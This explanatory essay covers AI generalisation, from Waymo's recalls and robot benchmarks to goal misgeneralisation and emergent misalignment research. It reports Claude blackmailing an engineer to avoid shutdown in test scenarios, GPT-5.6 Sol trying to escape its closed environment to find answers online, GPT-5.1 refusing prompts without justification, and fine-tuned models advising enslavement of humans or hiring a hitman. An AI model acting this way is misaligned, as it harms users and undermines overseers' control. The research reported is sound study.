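California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The November recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final fix at the end of the month, so its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. None of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

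At least 15 of the 24 entries in the two filings happened on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so one after another can drive into a badly marked closure. The requests during the blackout followed the same pattern, with one cause producing many failures at once.

These counts do not show whether the June update helped, because we would also need to know how many closures Waymo's cars met. Their failure rate fell a great deal if they met ten times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, but hardly changed if they met about the same number in both seasons.

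### A moving roadblock

California also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in which a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that others can clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

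Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he still slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He argues that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following, and that people improvise a new order when the usual one breaks down.

Of these cases, the traffic break comes closest to requiring a new rule, but Hogan did not have to learn one from repeated observation. He needed only the general knowledge that a police officer who swerves in front of traffic with lights flashing probably wants drivers to stay back. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A rule with such a narrow condition can easily miss new situations, which is another example of McCarthy's qualification problem.

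### Officers, school buses and floods

Waymo's second November recall concerns junctions where people direct traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, causing a collision. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

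When an officer orders a driver to stop and then disappears behind a lorry, the driver has to assume that the order still stands, much as Zeng and Davis's program concluded that a block was still in a closed box. A self-driving car that moves off once the officer is out of sight has failed to make this inference, though a designer could also fix the problem with a rule about how long an order lasts.

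An earlier recall was similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The cars had detected a reason to stop but did not respond to it for long enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

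According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, but only slow down instead of stopping. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps.

The filings are brief, so any diagnosis is partly a judgement, but these seem the most likely:

| Situation | Main kind of failure | State of the repair |
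|---|---|---|
| Dark signals in the blackout | Fallback: cars waited for advice in traffic | Waymo began adding outage information |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Perception: cars did not recognise the signs | Updated by June, but other closed-lane entries followed |
| Lanes closed with cones | Perception, wrong priorities, or both | No final fix by late November |
| Police traffic break | Missing general rule, or failure to apply one | Cars kept off freeways |
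| Officer hidden from view | Inference: the order seemed to lapse | Update complete |
| School buses | Inference: cars resumed too early | Updated, but violations continued |
| Flooded lanes | Missing or inadequate rule for the response | Tighter weather limits and new maps |

The engineers knew about all of these hazards, or easily could have, and few of them would count as unfamiliar by Chollet's standard. The hazards are therefore weak evidence that a car must infer new rules for itself. They are better evidence of how hard it is to make a known rule work in every form a known situation can take.

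### The overall safety record

A system that is much safer than people on average can still fail seriously. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. But they have also had grave incidents, including one in January 2026 in which a car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. Two federal agencies are investigating it.

Rare situations barely affect an average, as with cyclones in a global weather score. Count the human crash rate as 1, and suppose a car's rate is 0.05 in ordinary driving but 10 in an unusual situation that accounts for one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate is

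0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.051

If a self-driving car is ten times worse than a person in one rare situation, its overall reduction in crashes could fall from 95% to 94.9%, a change too small for any safety statistic to detect. The same calculation also weakens the case of Waymo's critics, because the car is still far safer than a person overall. Average crash rates are therefore useful for judging whether robotaxis save lives, but not how they cope with the unexpected.

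Crash statistics also leave out some harm and danger. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may never appear in a crash report, and neither may one that drives through a part of a construction zone that happens to be empty. Many failures at once can also do more harm than the same number spread over time. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what will happen in an earthquake, when blocked streets would do the most damage.

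### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Household robots face more varied surroundings than cars and have far less data to learn from. Many now run on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested whether such a model could work in homes that were not in its training data.

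The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 different places. This data made up 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other kinds of robot, simpler laboratory tasks, and pictures and text from the web. The company then sent robots into new homes to do jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom. Performance rose with the number of places in the training data. With about 100 places, the model did nearly as well as one trained on data from the test environments.

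This is impressive, and it fits the pattern in weather forecasting, where networks could apply what they had learned about storms in one region to storms in another. A stranger's kitchen is a new arrangement of mostly familiar things. The jobs were also familiar, so the experiment gives less evidence of how a robot would handle an unfamiliar problem, such as a burst pipe.

In Physical Intelligence's *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), robots learned from their own attempts and from people who stepped in to correct them, as well as from demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, this added practice more than doubled the rate at which they completed the work and roughly halved their failures. They improved through rounds of training on collected experience, which is slower than working out a new rule in the middle of a job.

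### Small changes to familiar tasks

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. In its standard test, the objects, instructions and layout closely match those in training, and good models succeed more than 90% of the time. Two studies from October 2025 changed these conditions.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) varied the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Success rates fell sharply from above 90%, in some settings to zero. Models still made grasping movements when the researchers had replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and they produced the same movements when the instruction was gibberish.

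*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven factors separately, including lighting, background, camera angle and the robot arm's starting pose. Modest changes to the camera or the starting pose could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions had little effect because the models largely ignored them.

The training data explains much of this. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a model can learn the usual movement for that scene and ignore the instruction. The small language models similarly learned a wrong rule that fitted their letter puzzles.

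Sensitivity to camera angle also has a geometric explanation. If a camera turns by 5 degrees and the model does not allow for it, an object one metre away seems to have shifted by about 9 centimetres, which is enough to miss a cup. The correct movement for a given image has changed, so this is a case of concept shift.

These results are consistent with the tests in unfamiliar homes, because the LIBERO models learned their tasks from a narrow set of very similar scenes, while π0.5 learned from about 100 places and many other sources. Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to the latest robots. The scores are still a good reason to distrust high results on tests that closely resemble the training data.

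### Why physical systems have a harder problem

The ARC-AGI-3 games pause between moves, but a car at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres every second. If it first detects a row of cones 100 metres ahead, it has about three and a half seconds to interpret them, and it cannot test its interpretation by driving through them. Stopping is not always safe either, because a stationary car on a freeway is a hazard.

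Experiments also do more damage in the physical world than in a game. A robot can learn how fragile a glass is by squeezing it too hard, but this breaks the glass. When a mistake could injure someone, even one informative failure may be unacceptable, so designers have to limit the exploration that would help the machine most.

Checking a repair also takes a lot of data. Suppose engineers want to be 95% sure that a robot fails at a task less than once in 1,000 attempts. They need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, because a robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average would have a 5% chance of managing that. At five minutes per attempt, this takes 250 hours. The result applies only to the conditions they tested, so a new camera angle or a different kind of cup may require another 250 hours. For a car, the situation may also be too rare to come up 3,000 times on real roads.

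Simulation makes trials cheaper and safer, but it can reproduce only what somebody has modelled, as with the game engine's single roadside texture.

One advantage fleets have over human drivers is that every car can benefit from one car's mistake. So far this has been a slow process. After the May incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving for about five weeks while it prepared its update. People did the induction, and the cars avoided the unfamiliar closures in the meantime.

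## Do systems that generalise do so in the way their designers intended?

The simulated robot arms that ignored their instructions had learned a rule that fitted their training data but was not the one their designers wanted. Many rules can fit the training data equally well and differ only on cases outside it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The learner's inductive bias determines which rule it adopts, and the designers may not find out which rule it has adopted until the system meets an unfamiliar case.

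### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered a set of restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that did not. A model trained on these learned to predict that a review was positive whenever it mentioned the ambiance, which is wrong if the customer is complaining about it.

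Developers of commercial chatbots create shortcuts by accident. They combine many data sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or writing code, but each also has quirks of wording that nobody meant to teach. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could clearly add, but something in the form of the question seems to have triggered a habit of contradicting the user. In Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, the researchers traced many such failures to specific patterns in the data.

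They also built a tool that searches for these failures. It proposed 75 prompts for each model. GPT-5.1 refused all of its prompts without justification, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so for only about one. These figures measure how easy the failures are to find, not how often users encounter them.

A learned habit can also spread further than its designers intended. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The reward applied only when the model was given the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI had also reused some of its models' answers as training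 examples, which probably helped the habit spread.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

A misplaced rule matters more in a system that acts. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent can become incompetent and get stuck or move about aimlessly. It can also remain competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, the best known of them in a video game called CoinRun.

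The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Throughout training, going right and getting the coin had led to the same reward.

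An agent that simply runs right will pick up many coins in passing, so a score that looks like partial success may not show that the agent was seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

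Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end. When they let it pass through the wall, it kept going in all 114 cases. But the part of the system that estimates the value of each position gave the highest value to standing at the wall. Training on a single reward had therefore produced two different wrong goals in the same agent.

To separate this from incompetence, they ask whether an agent's path τ is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by fixed reactions with no goal. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and

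P(τ given some goal) > P(τ given fixed reactions)

They tried this on paths they had constructed on a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for an agent that knew only one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The agent was much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and more variation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the amount of variation an agent needs evidently depends on the task. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the corner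 as a guide until the cheese was placed across quite a large area in training.

Designers also have to work out which features to vary in training. In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers had wanted the agent to find lines.

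*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimise its worst-case regret. An agent that always runs right loses most when the coin is somewhere else, so this method puts more weight on such levels, if the training set includes them. In *CoinRun*, an agent using an algorithm called ACE learned to pursue the coin through further training on levels with displaced coins, without being told its reward on those levels. Seeing levels where the coin was not at the end was apparently enough to reveal the ambiguity between the two goals.

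Language models can also keep an ability but stop using it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small model to play two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. At first the model played each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy rose to 63% on those and fell to zero on the same questions labelled B, because the model now always played Alice. The set-up is artificial, but it rules out forgetting as the explanation.

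Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results. Incompetence can also kill people, but some kinds of harm take many correct steps in a row, which only a competent system can carry out.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

In early 2025 researchers found that training a model on code could affect its answers on almost any subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small data set of 6,000 coding requests. Each request was paired with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes this experiment and its follow-ups.

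As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers wanted, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

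The eight main questions were picked partly because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. That is still well above zero for a model trained only on code.

Control models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Since the code was the same, the apparent intent behind it seems to matter. An assistant that hides flaws in a user's program is deceiving the user, unless the user asked for them. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not show the same broad misalignment.

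This is another case of underspecification. None of the 6,000 examples showed how to answer questions about anything except code. The examples fit both the rule "put flaws in code and otherwise behave as before" and the rule "be harmful". According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, can become misaligned in the same way, so the safety training that chatbots receive can't be the only cause.

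Studies of the networks' internal workings give some support to the idea of a general "be harmful" rule. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by how much they contributed to misaligned answers. Three of the top five were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, and showed that superficial features of the data can mislead researchers. A few good examples seemed to correct its models almost at once, but largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned repeatedly.

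### How common is it, and can developers prevent it?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Other data can produce the effect in smaller models. Betley and colleagues report rates of up to 40% in work that used bad medical, financial or sporting advice. The effect tends to be stronger in larger models, so it is unlikely to disappear just because models improve.

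Models also seem to learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In 5 of the 7 training runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping early while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, because in their 32-billion-parameter model the skill kept improving as misalignment grew. Early stopping may also leave some misalignment behind, since under adversarial prompts one of the large models behaved much like its fully trained version even when its training was stopped early.

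Other remedies can hide the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also still gave misaligned answers when prompts resembled the code data.

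Underspecification explains this too, because the good conversations contradict the rule "always be harmful" but not the rule "be harmful when the request looks like programming". In a second experiment, the researchers mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes with harmless recipes for other food. A model trained on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

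A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model is less likely to generalise from that behaviour to a bad character. This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but similar instructions could bring it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. All three remedies reduced the overall rate of misalignment, but a developer who tests only with ordinary questions could wrongly believe that the problem has gone.

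### Generalisation is not enough

All of these systems generalised. The CoinRun agent could cross levels it had never seen, and GPT-4o applied what it had learned from programming to marriage advice. GPT-4o would have been safer if it had generalised less. Generalising beyond the training data is therefore not sufficient for robust operation, though it may be necessary. The system also has to pick the right rule, and when several rules fit its data, it needs further information to choose between them, such as more varied examples or a person's explanation of what was wanted.

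### Can good behaviour spread in the same way?

Good lessons might spread from one subject to all the others, as bad ones can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They gave one model a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training overall but none on these traits. The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests for deception and cheating. Training on these traits using only conversations about health also improved behaviour in other areas.

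This is the best evidence that broad generalisation can help, though many of the tests measure related things, so they are not 44 independent confirmations. The trained model also resisted later training on bad medical advice much better than a comparison model did. But the researchers acknowledge that this resistance may not come from the good traits specifically, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning.

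Anthropic's results suggest that good behaviour generalises better when training includes the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional scenarios where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and led to better results on a broader assessment. A refusal is consistent with many rules, including "refuse in stories like this one", and giving a reason for it reduces their number.

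Training that improves a model's behaviour in some situations does not always improve it in others. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on stories about well-behaved AI with one trained on stories about badly behaved AI. The two models differed on questions close to the stories, but not consistently in more realistic conversations and tasks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that early training on texts about well-behaved AI improved a model's default behaviour but did not really protect it against emergent misalignment.

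*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Developers can use such documents to steer what a model learns from fine-tuning. But someone who sees only the fine-tuning examples cannot tell which values the model will learn from them.

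## How can induction and deduction be combined in one system?

Russell described in 1986 how induction supplies general rules and deduction applies them. He noted that AI research had split along roughly the same line, into machine learning and knowledge-based systems. When several rules fit the same examples, a system that uses both kinds of inference can deduce what each rule predicts for a new case and then see which prediction comes true.

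The main reason to combine induction and deduction is that they tend to fail in different ways. According to van Harmelen and ten Teije, who call both kinds of system brittle, learning systems need a lot of data and often do badly on a new task, even one that closely resembles the old one. Reasoning systems depend on knowledge that experts have to write down, cope badly with exceptions and noise, and slow down as the number of possible combinations explodes.

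Russell also wanted deduction to help with induction. In his theory, a broad regularity supports a new rule if the regularity, taken as literally true, would let someone deduce the rule from the cases observed so far. The regularity also needs its own evidence from elsewhere. He wrote a program to search for forms that such arguments could take. There were 20 ways to take one step back from the simplest rule, and about 350 ways to take another step from each. Many of the resulting forms matched nothing plausible in the real world, but the program could not filter them out, so Russell picked out the promising ones himself.

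*An Integrated Framework for Learning and Reasoning*, by Giraud-Carrier and Martinez, describes FLARE, an early program that used one set of rules for both induction and deduction. A teacher could supply some rules, and FLARE induced others from examples by dropping conditions that seemed irrelevant. It then reasoned from all of them and revised them as new evidence came in. But people had to translate every fact by hand into a fixed list of attributes, and FLARE could not express a rule about anything outside that list.

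### An example with three rules

Suppose someone is playing an unfamiliar game like those in ARC-AGI-3 and controls a red square. She presses the right key, and the square moves one cell to the right. She presses the up key, and nothing happens. There is a grey cell directly above the square. At least three rules fit these two moves:

- The up key does nothing in this game.
- Grey cells block movement.
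- Every second key press fails.

Thinking of these rules is abduction. The player can then deduce what each one predicts for any sequence of keys, assuming that there are no other grey cells nearby:

| Next keys | If the up key does nothing | If grey cells block | If every second press fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 right | 1 right | 1 right |
| Up | No movement | No movement | 1 up |
| Right, up | 1 right | 1 right, 1 up | 1 right |
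| Right, right, up | 2 right | 2 right, 1 up | 1 right, 1 up |

She would learn nothing from pressing right once, because all three rules predict the same result. Pressing right twice and then up distinguishes all three. If she wants to use fewer moves on average, she can press up first. If the square moves, she has her answer after one press. Otherwise, she presses right and then up to distinguish the other two rules. If the rules are equally likely, this takes an average of 2⅓ presses instead of three.

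Suppose the square ends up two cells to the right and one cell up. The player can deduce that two of her rules are false, but not that the remaining one is true. The rule "Grey cells block movement on this level only" would have passed the same test. When she relies on her remaining rule in the next level, she is using induction again.

### Guess and check

In a guess-and-check system, one part suggests answers that may be wrong, and an exact procedure tests them. The AI proofs of 2026 that came with Lean certificates used this design. A language model writes a candidate proof and Lean checks every step. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message and the model tries again. The correctness of the final proof depends only on the checker, so a poor model makes the system slow or unsuccessful but not unsound.

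Good guesses make the search feasible. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 100 permitted options at each. A blind search might have to try up to 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, sequences. A model that picks the right option half the time would need about a million (2²⁰) attempts. If it first splits the proof into four lemmas of five steps and checks each one as it goes, it needs about 32 attempts per lemma, or 128 in total. But Lean can only check whether the model has proved a lemma, not whether the lemma will be useful.

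The check can also be a measurement. NVIDIA (2026) describes an agent called AVO that speeds up the small programs that run on graphics chips. It writes a new version, runs it on the hardware, and uses the result to decide what to try next. AVO explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions, which performed up to 10.5% better than FlashAttention-4, an established program for the same job. Unlike a proof, a measurement covers only the conditions the engineers tested.

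Many problems have no exact checker, and how best to search for answers to them is still an open question. Designers can use a few tests or another model's assessment instead, but when right answers are rare, even a small error rate can leave most of the accepted answers wrong. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right, and a checker accepts every right candidate and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it will accept 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted answers are right. Generating more candidates does not change this percentage. A second check with the same error rate would raise it to 91%, but only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two language models trained on similar text may well accept the same wrong answer.

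### Rules written as programs

In program induction, a system searches for a program that reproduces the observed examples, which is induction, and then runs it on new ones, which is deduction. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the "refinement loop", a cycle of writing, testing and revising a solution for each puzzle, as the defining theme of that year's work.

Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, applies this cycle to the ARC-AGI-3 games:

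1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how these will change after each action.
3. It runs the program on the record of past moves and compares the predictions with what happened.
4. It revises the program where they differ.
5. It tries out plans inside the program, then carries out a promising one in the real game.
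6. If the game does not respond as predicted, it goes back and revises the program or the plan.

The program might include a rule that pressing a key moves the red square one cell unless the destination is grey. Testing a plan inside the program uses no moves in the game, so it doesn't lower the score.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 98.98% with Schema. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The reruns used the stronger Claude Fable 5 in place of Opus and more reasoning effort for Sol. Part of Sol's gain may also come from better memory, which alone raised its score to 38.3% in OpenAI's tests. If so, the rest of Schema accounts for about 57 of the 82 points gained. All of these scores are on the easier public games, which were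 available before Sol's release.

Contest entries have also used program induction on hidden puzzles. In Frieder's system, several agents work on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in separate workspaces, where they write and test programs that turn the first grid into the second. A "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard. Its language model has 176 billion parameters, so Frieder had to remove parts of it and store others at low precision to fit it onto four small graphics cards. Frieder concludes in *No Silver Bullets* that the result came from many such choices together, so it is hard to say how much of the score is due to program induction.

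### Who supplies the vocabulary?

The player could consider the rule "grey cells block movement" only because she already had the idea of an obstacle. A program search has the same limitation. If the designer supplies operations such as "rotate" and "fill", the search can find only rules it can build from them in a reasonable time.

A language model that writes ordinary code has a much larger vocabulary, learned from human text and programs. ARC Prize describes SOAR, a system that trains a language model further on the record of its own searches. SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without a hand-designed set of operations. Adding vocabulary by hand can even make results worse, as Faisal reports Tufa Labs found when it gave hand-crafted tools to its contest agent, which writes its own code.

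This only partly solves the problem. A model that borrows human terms mostly avoids oddities like "grue", but it may lack a term for something people have never had to describe. The ARC-AGI-3 games cannot show how serious this limitation is, because their designers built them from basic ideas that nearly everyone shares.

### Does writing a program help?

Schema's results do not show which part of the method matters. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this by building four versions of one agent. One only had to describe each game's rules in words. Another also had to write them as a program. The next added regular prompts to simplify the program, and the last added tools for replaying past moves, with instructions to match every recorded grid exactly. All four could run code if they wanted to. These are their average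 scores on the 25 public games:

| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The model and its reasoning effort often mattered more than the method. Requiring a program raised the score in only one of the four rows. The version with replay always scored highest, but its lead over the next best ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 points. It also used about two to three times as much computing as the words-only version. Each version played each game once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

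In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the words-only version finished all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. An updated replay version used 55% fewer, but at more than three times the computing cost. So a strong model can do well without being told to write a program, at least on these games.

As Rodionov acknowledges, a program that reproduces every past move may still be wrong about moves nobody has tried. All three rules for the red square, for example, would pass a replay of the first two moves. An agent that only replays old moves can therefore become confident in a wrong rule, so it also has to choose new moves that would expose the error.

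### When to abandon a rule

A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but an agent can nearly always patch its rule with an exception. If every second press seems to fail except the seventh, the program can list the seventh press as a special case. One way to decide when to stop patching is to weight rules by their length, favouring shorter ones. Suppose a rule takes 30 bits and each exception adds 12, while a rival rule takes 60 bits and needs no exceptions. The patched rule is still shorter with two exceptions, at 54 bits, but a third brings it to 66 and makes the rival the better choice.

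This works only if the agent has thought of the rival. In Rodionov's experiments with the same model, the replay version scored 4.76 on one game and the words-only version scored 90.56. Rodionov attributes this to tunnel vision, because the replay version did far better on that game in other runs. In a batch that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, an agent used 1,008 actions on the first level of a game, which takes people 61.

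The remedies so far are fairly crude. Rodionov added a prompt for agents that lose a level after spending more than 50 further actions on it. The prompt tells the agent to look for evidence it has overlooked, form a new hypothesis and state a different plan. The score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8 to 82.0, although Rodionov had also made the game software faster, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase. NVIDIA's AVO has a supervisor that watches the whole search and can intervene when progress stalls. Both methods react to a lack of progress, so neither helps much when the agent can still win levels with a wrong rule.

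### One network or separate parts?

Some of the best evidence for separate parts comes from Case and Danger. AlexNot, their system without a neural network, keeps a varied population of candidate programs, changes them at random, and favours those that compress the examples best. Simple pattern-matchers guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by itself. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24.0%, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

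The pair would have scored about 24% if NVARC could already solve every puzzle that AlexNot could, and about 34% if their successes were independent, since 1 − (0.76 × 0.867) = 0.34. The actual score is closer to 34%, which suggests that the two systems solve rather different puzzles, though the comparison is rough because the three scores come from different sets of puzzles. AlexNot needs less than five minutes for all 240 contest puzzles, so including it adds very little computing time.

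With stronger models, designers have less need to divide up the work. NVIDIA researchers had built DreamTeam, a system of six specialised agents that shared a program of each game. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) replaces the six with a single agent and about 50 lines of instructions. With GPT-5.5 and a two-hour limit, this agent scored 50.2% on the public games, above DreamTeam's earlier record. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra later wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the hidden games in its own notes.

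According to *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 新智元, the developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for making moves, and a log of what had happened so far, but did not tell it to build anything. Opus wrote 269 programs, nearly 12,700 lines in total. It wrote code to pick out the objects in all 25 public games and search functions for 23 of them, but full simulators for only 9. It scored 96.2%, so it evidently did not need a complete program of most games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same set-up. In 7 of its 25 sessions it tried to break out of its closed environment to look for answers online, so a system that searches for any way to win will not necessarily try to learn the rules.

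So one network can apparently propose rules, choose experiments and decide when to write code, but it still benefits from running that code outside the network. If a model works out a plan's consequences in its own reasoning and gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 13% chance of getting 200 steps right. A computer running a correct program will get all 200 right.

### Training a network in each kind of inference

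Developers can try to train one network in both induction and deduction. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, used about 17,000 puzzles that require no knowledge of the world. The deduction puzzles involve working out which statements must be true or false to satisfy a logical formula. The induction puzzles involve finding the next number in a sequence. The abduction puzzles involve working out which facts would make a goal true under a given set of rules. The researchers trained two models, each with eight billion parameters, on one type of puzzle or on all three, using solutions written by two larger models.

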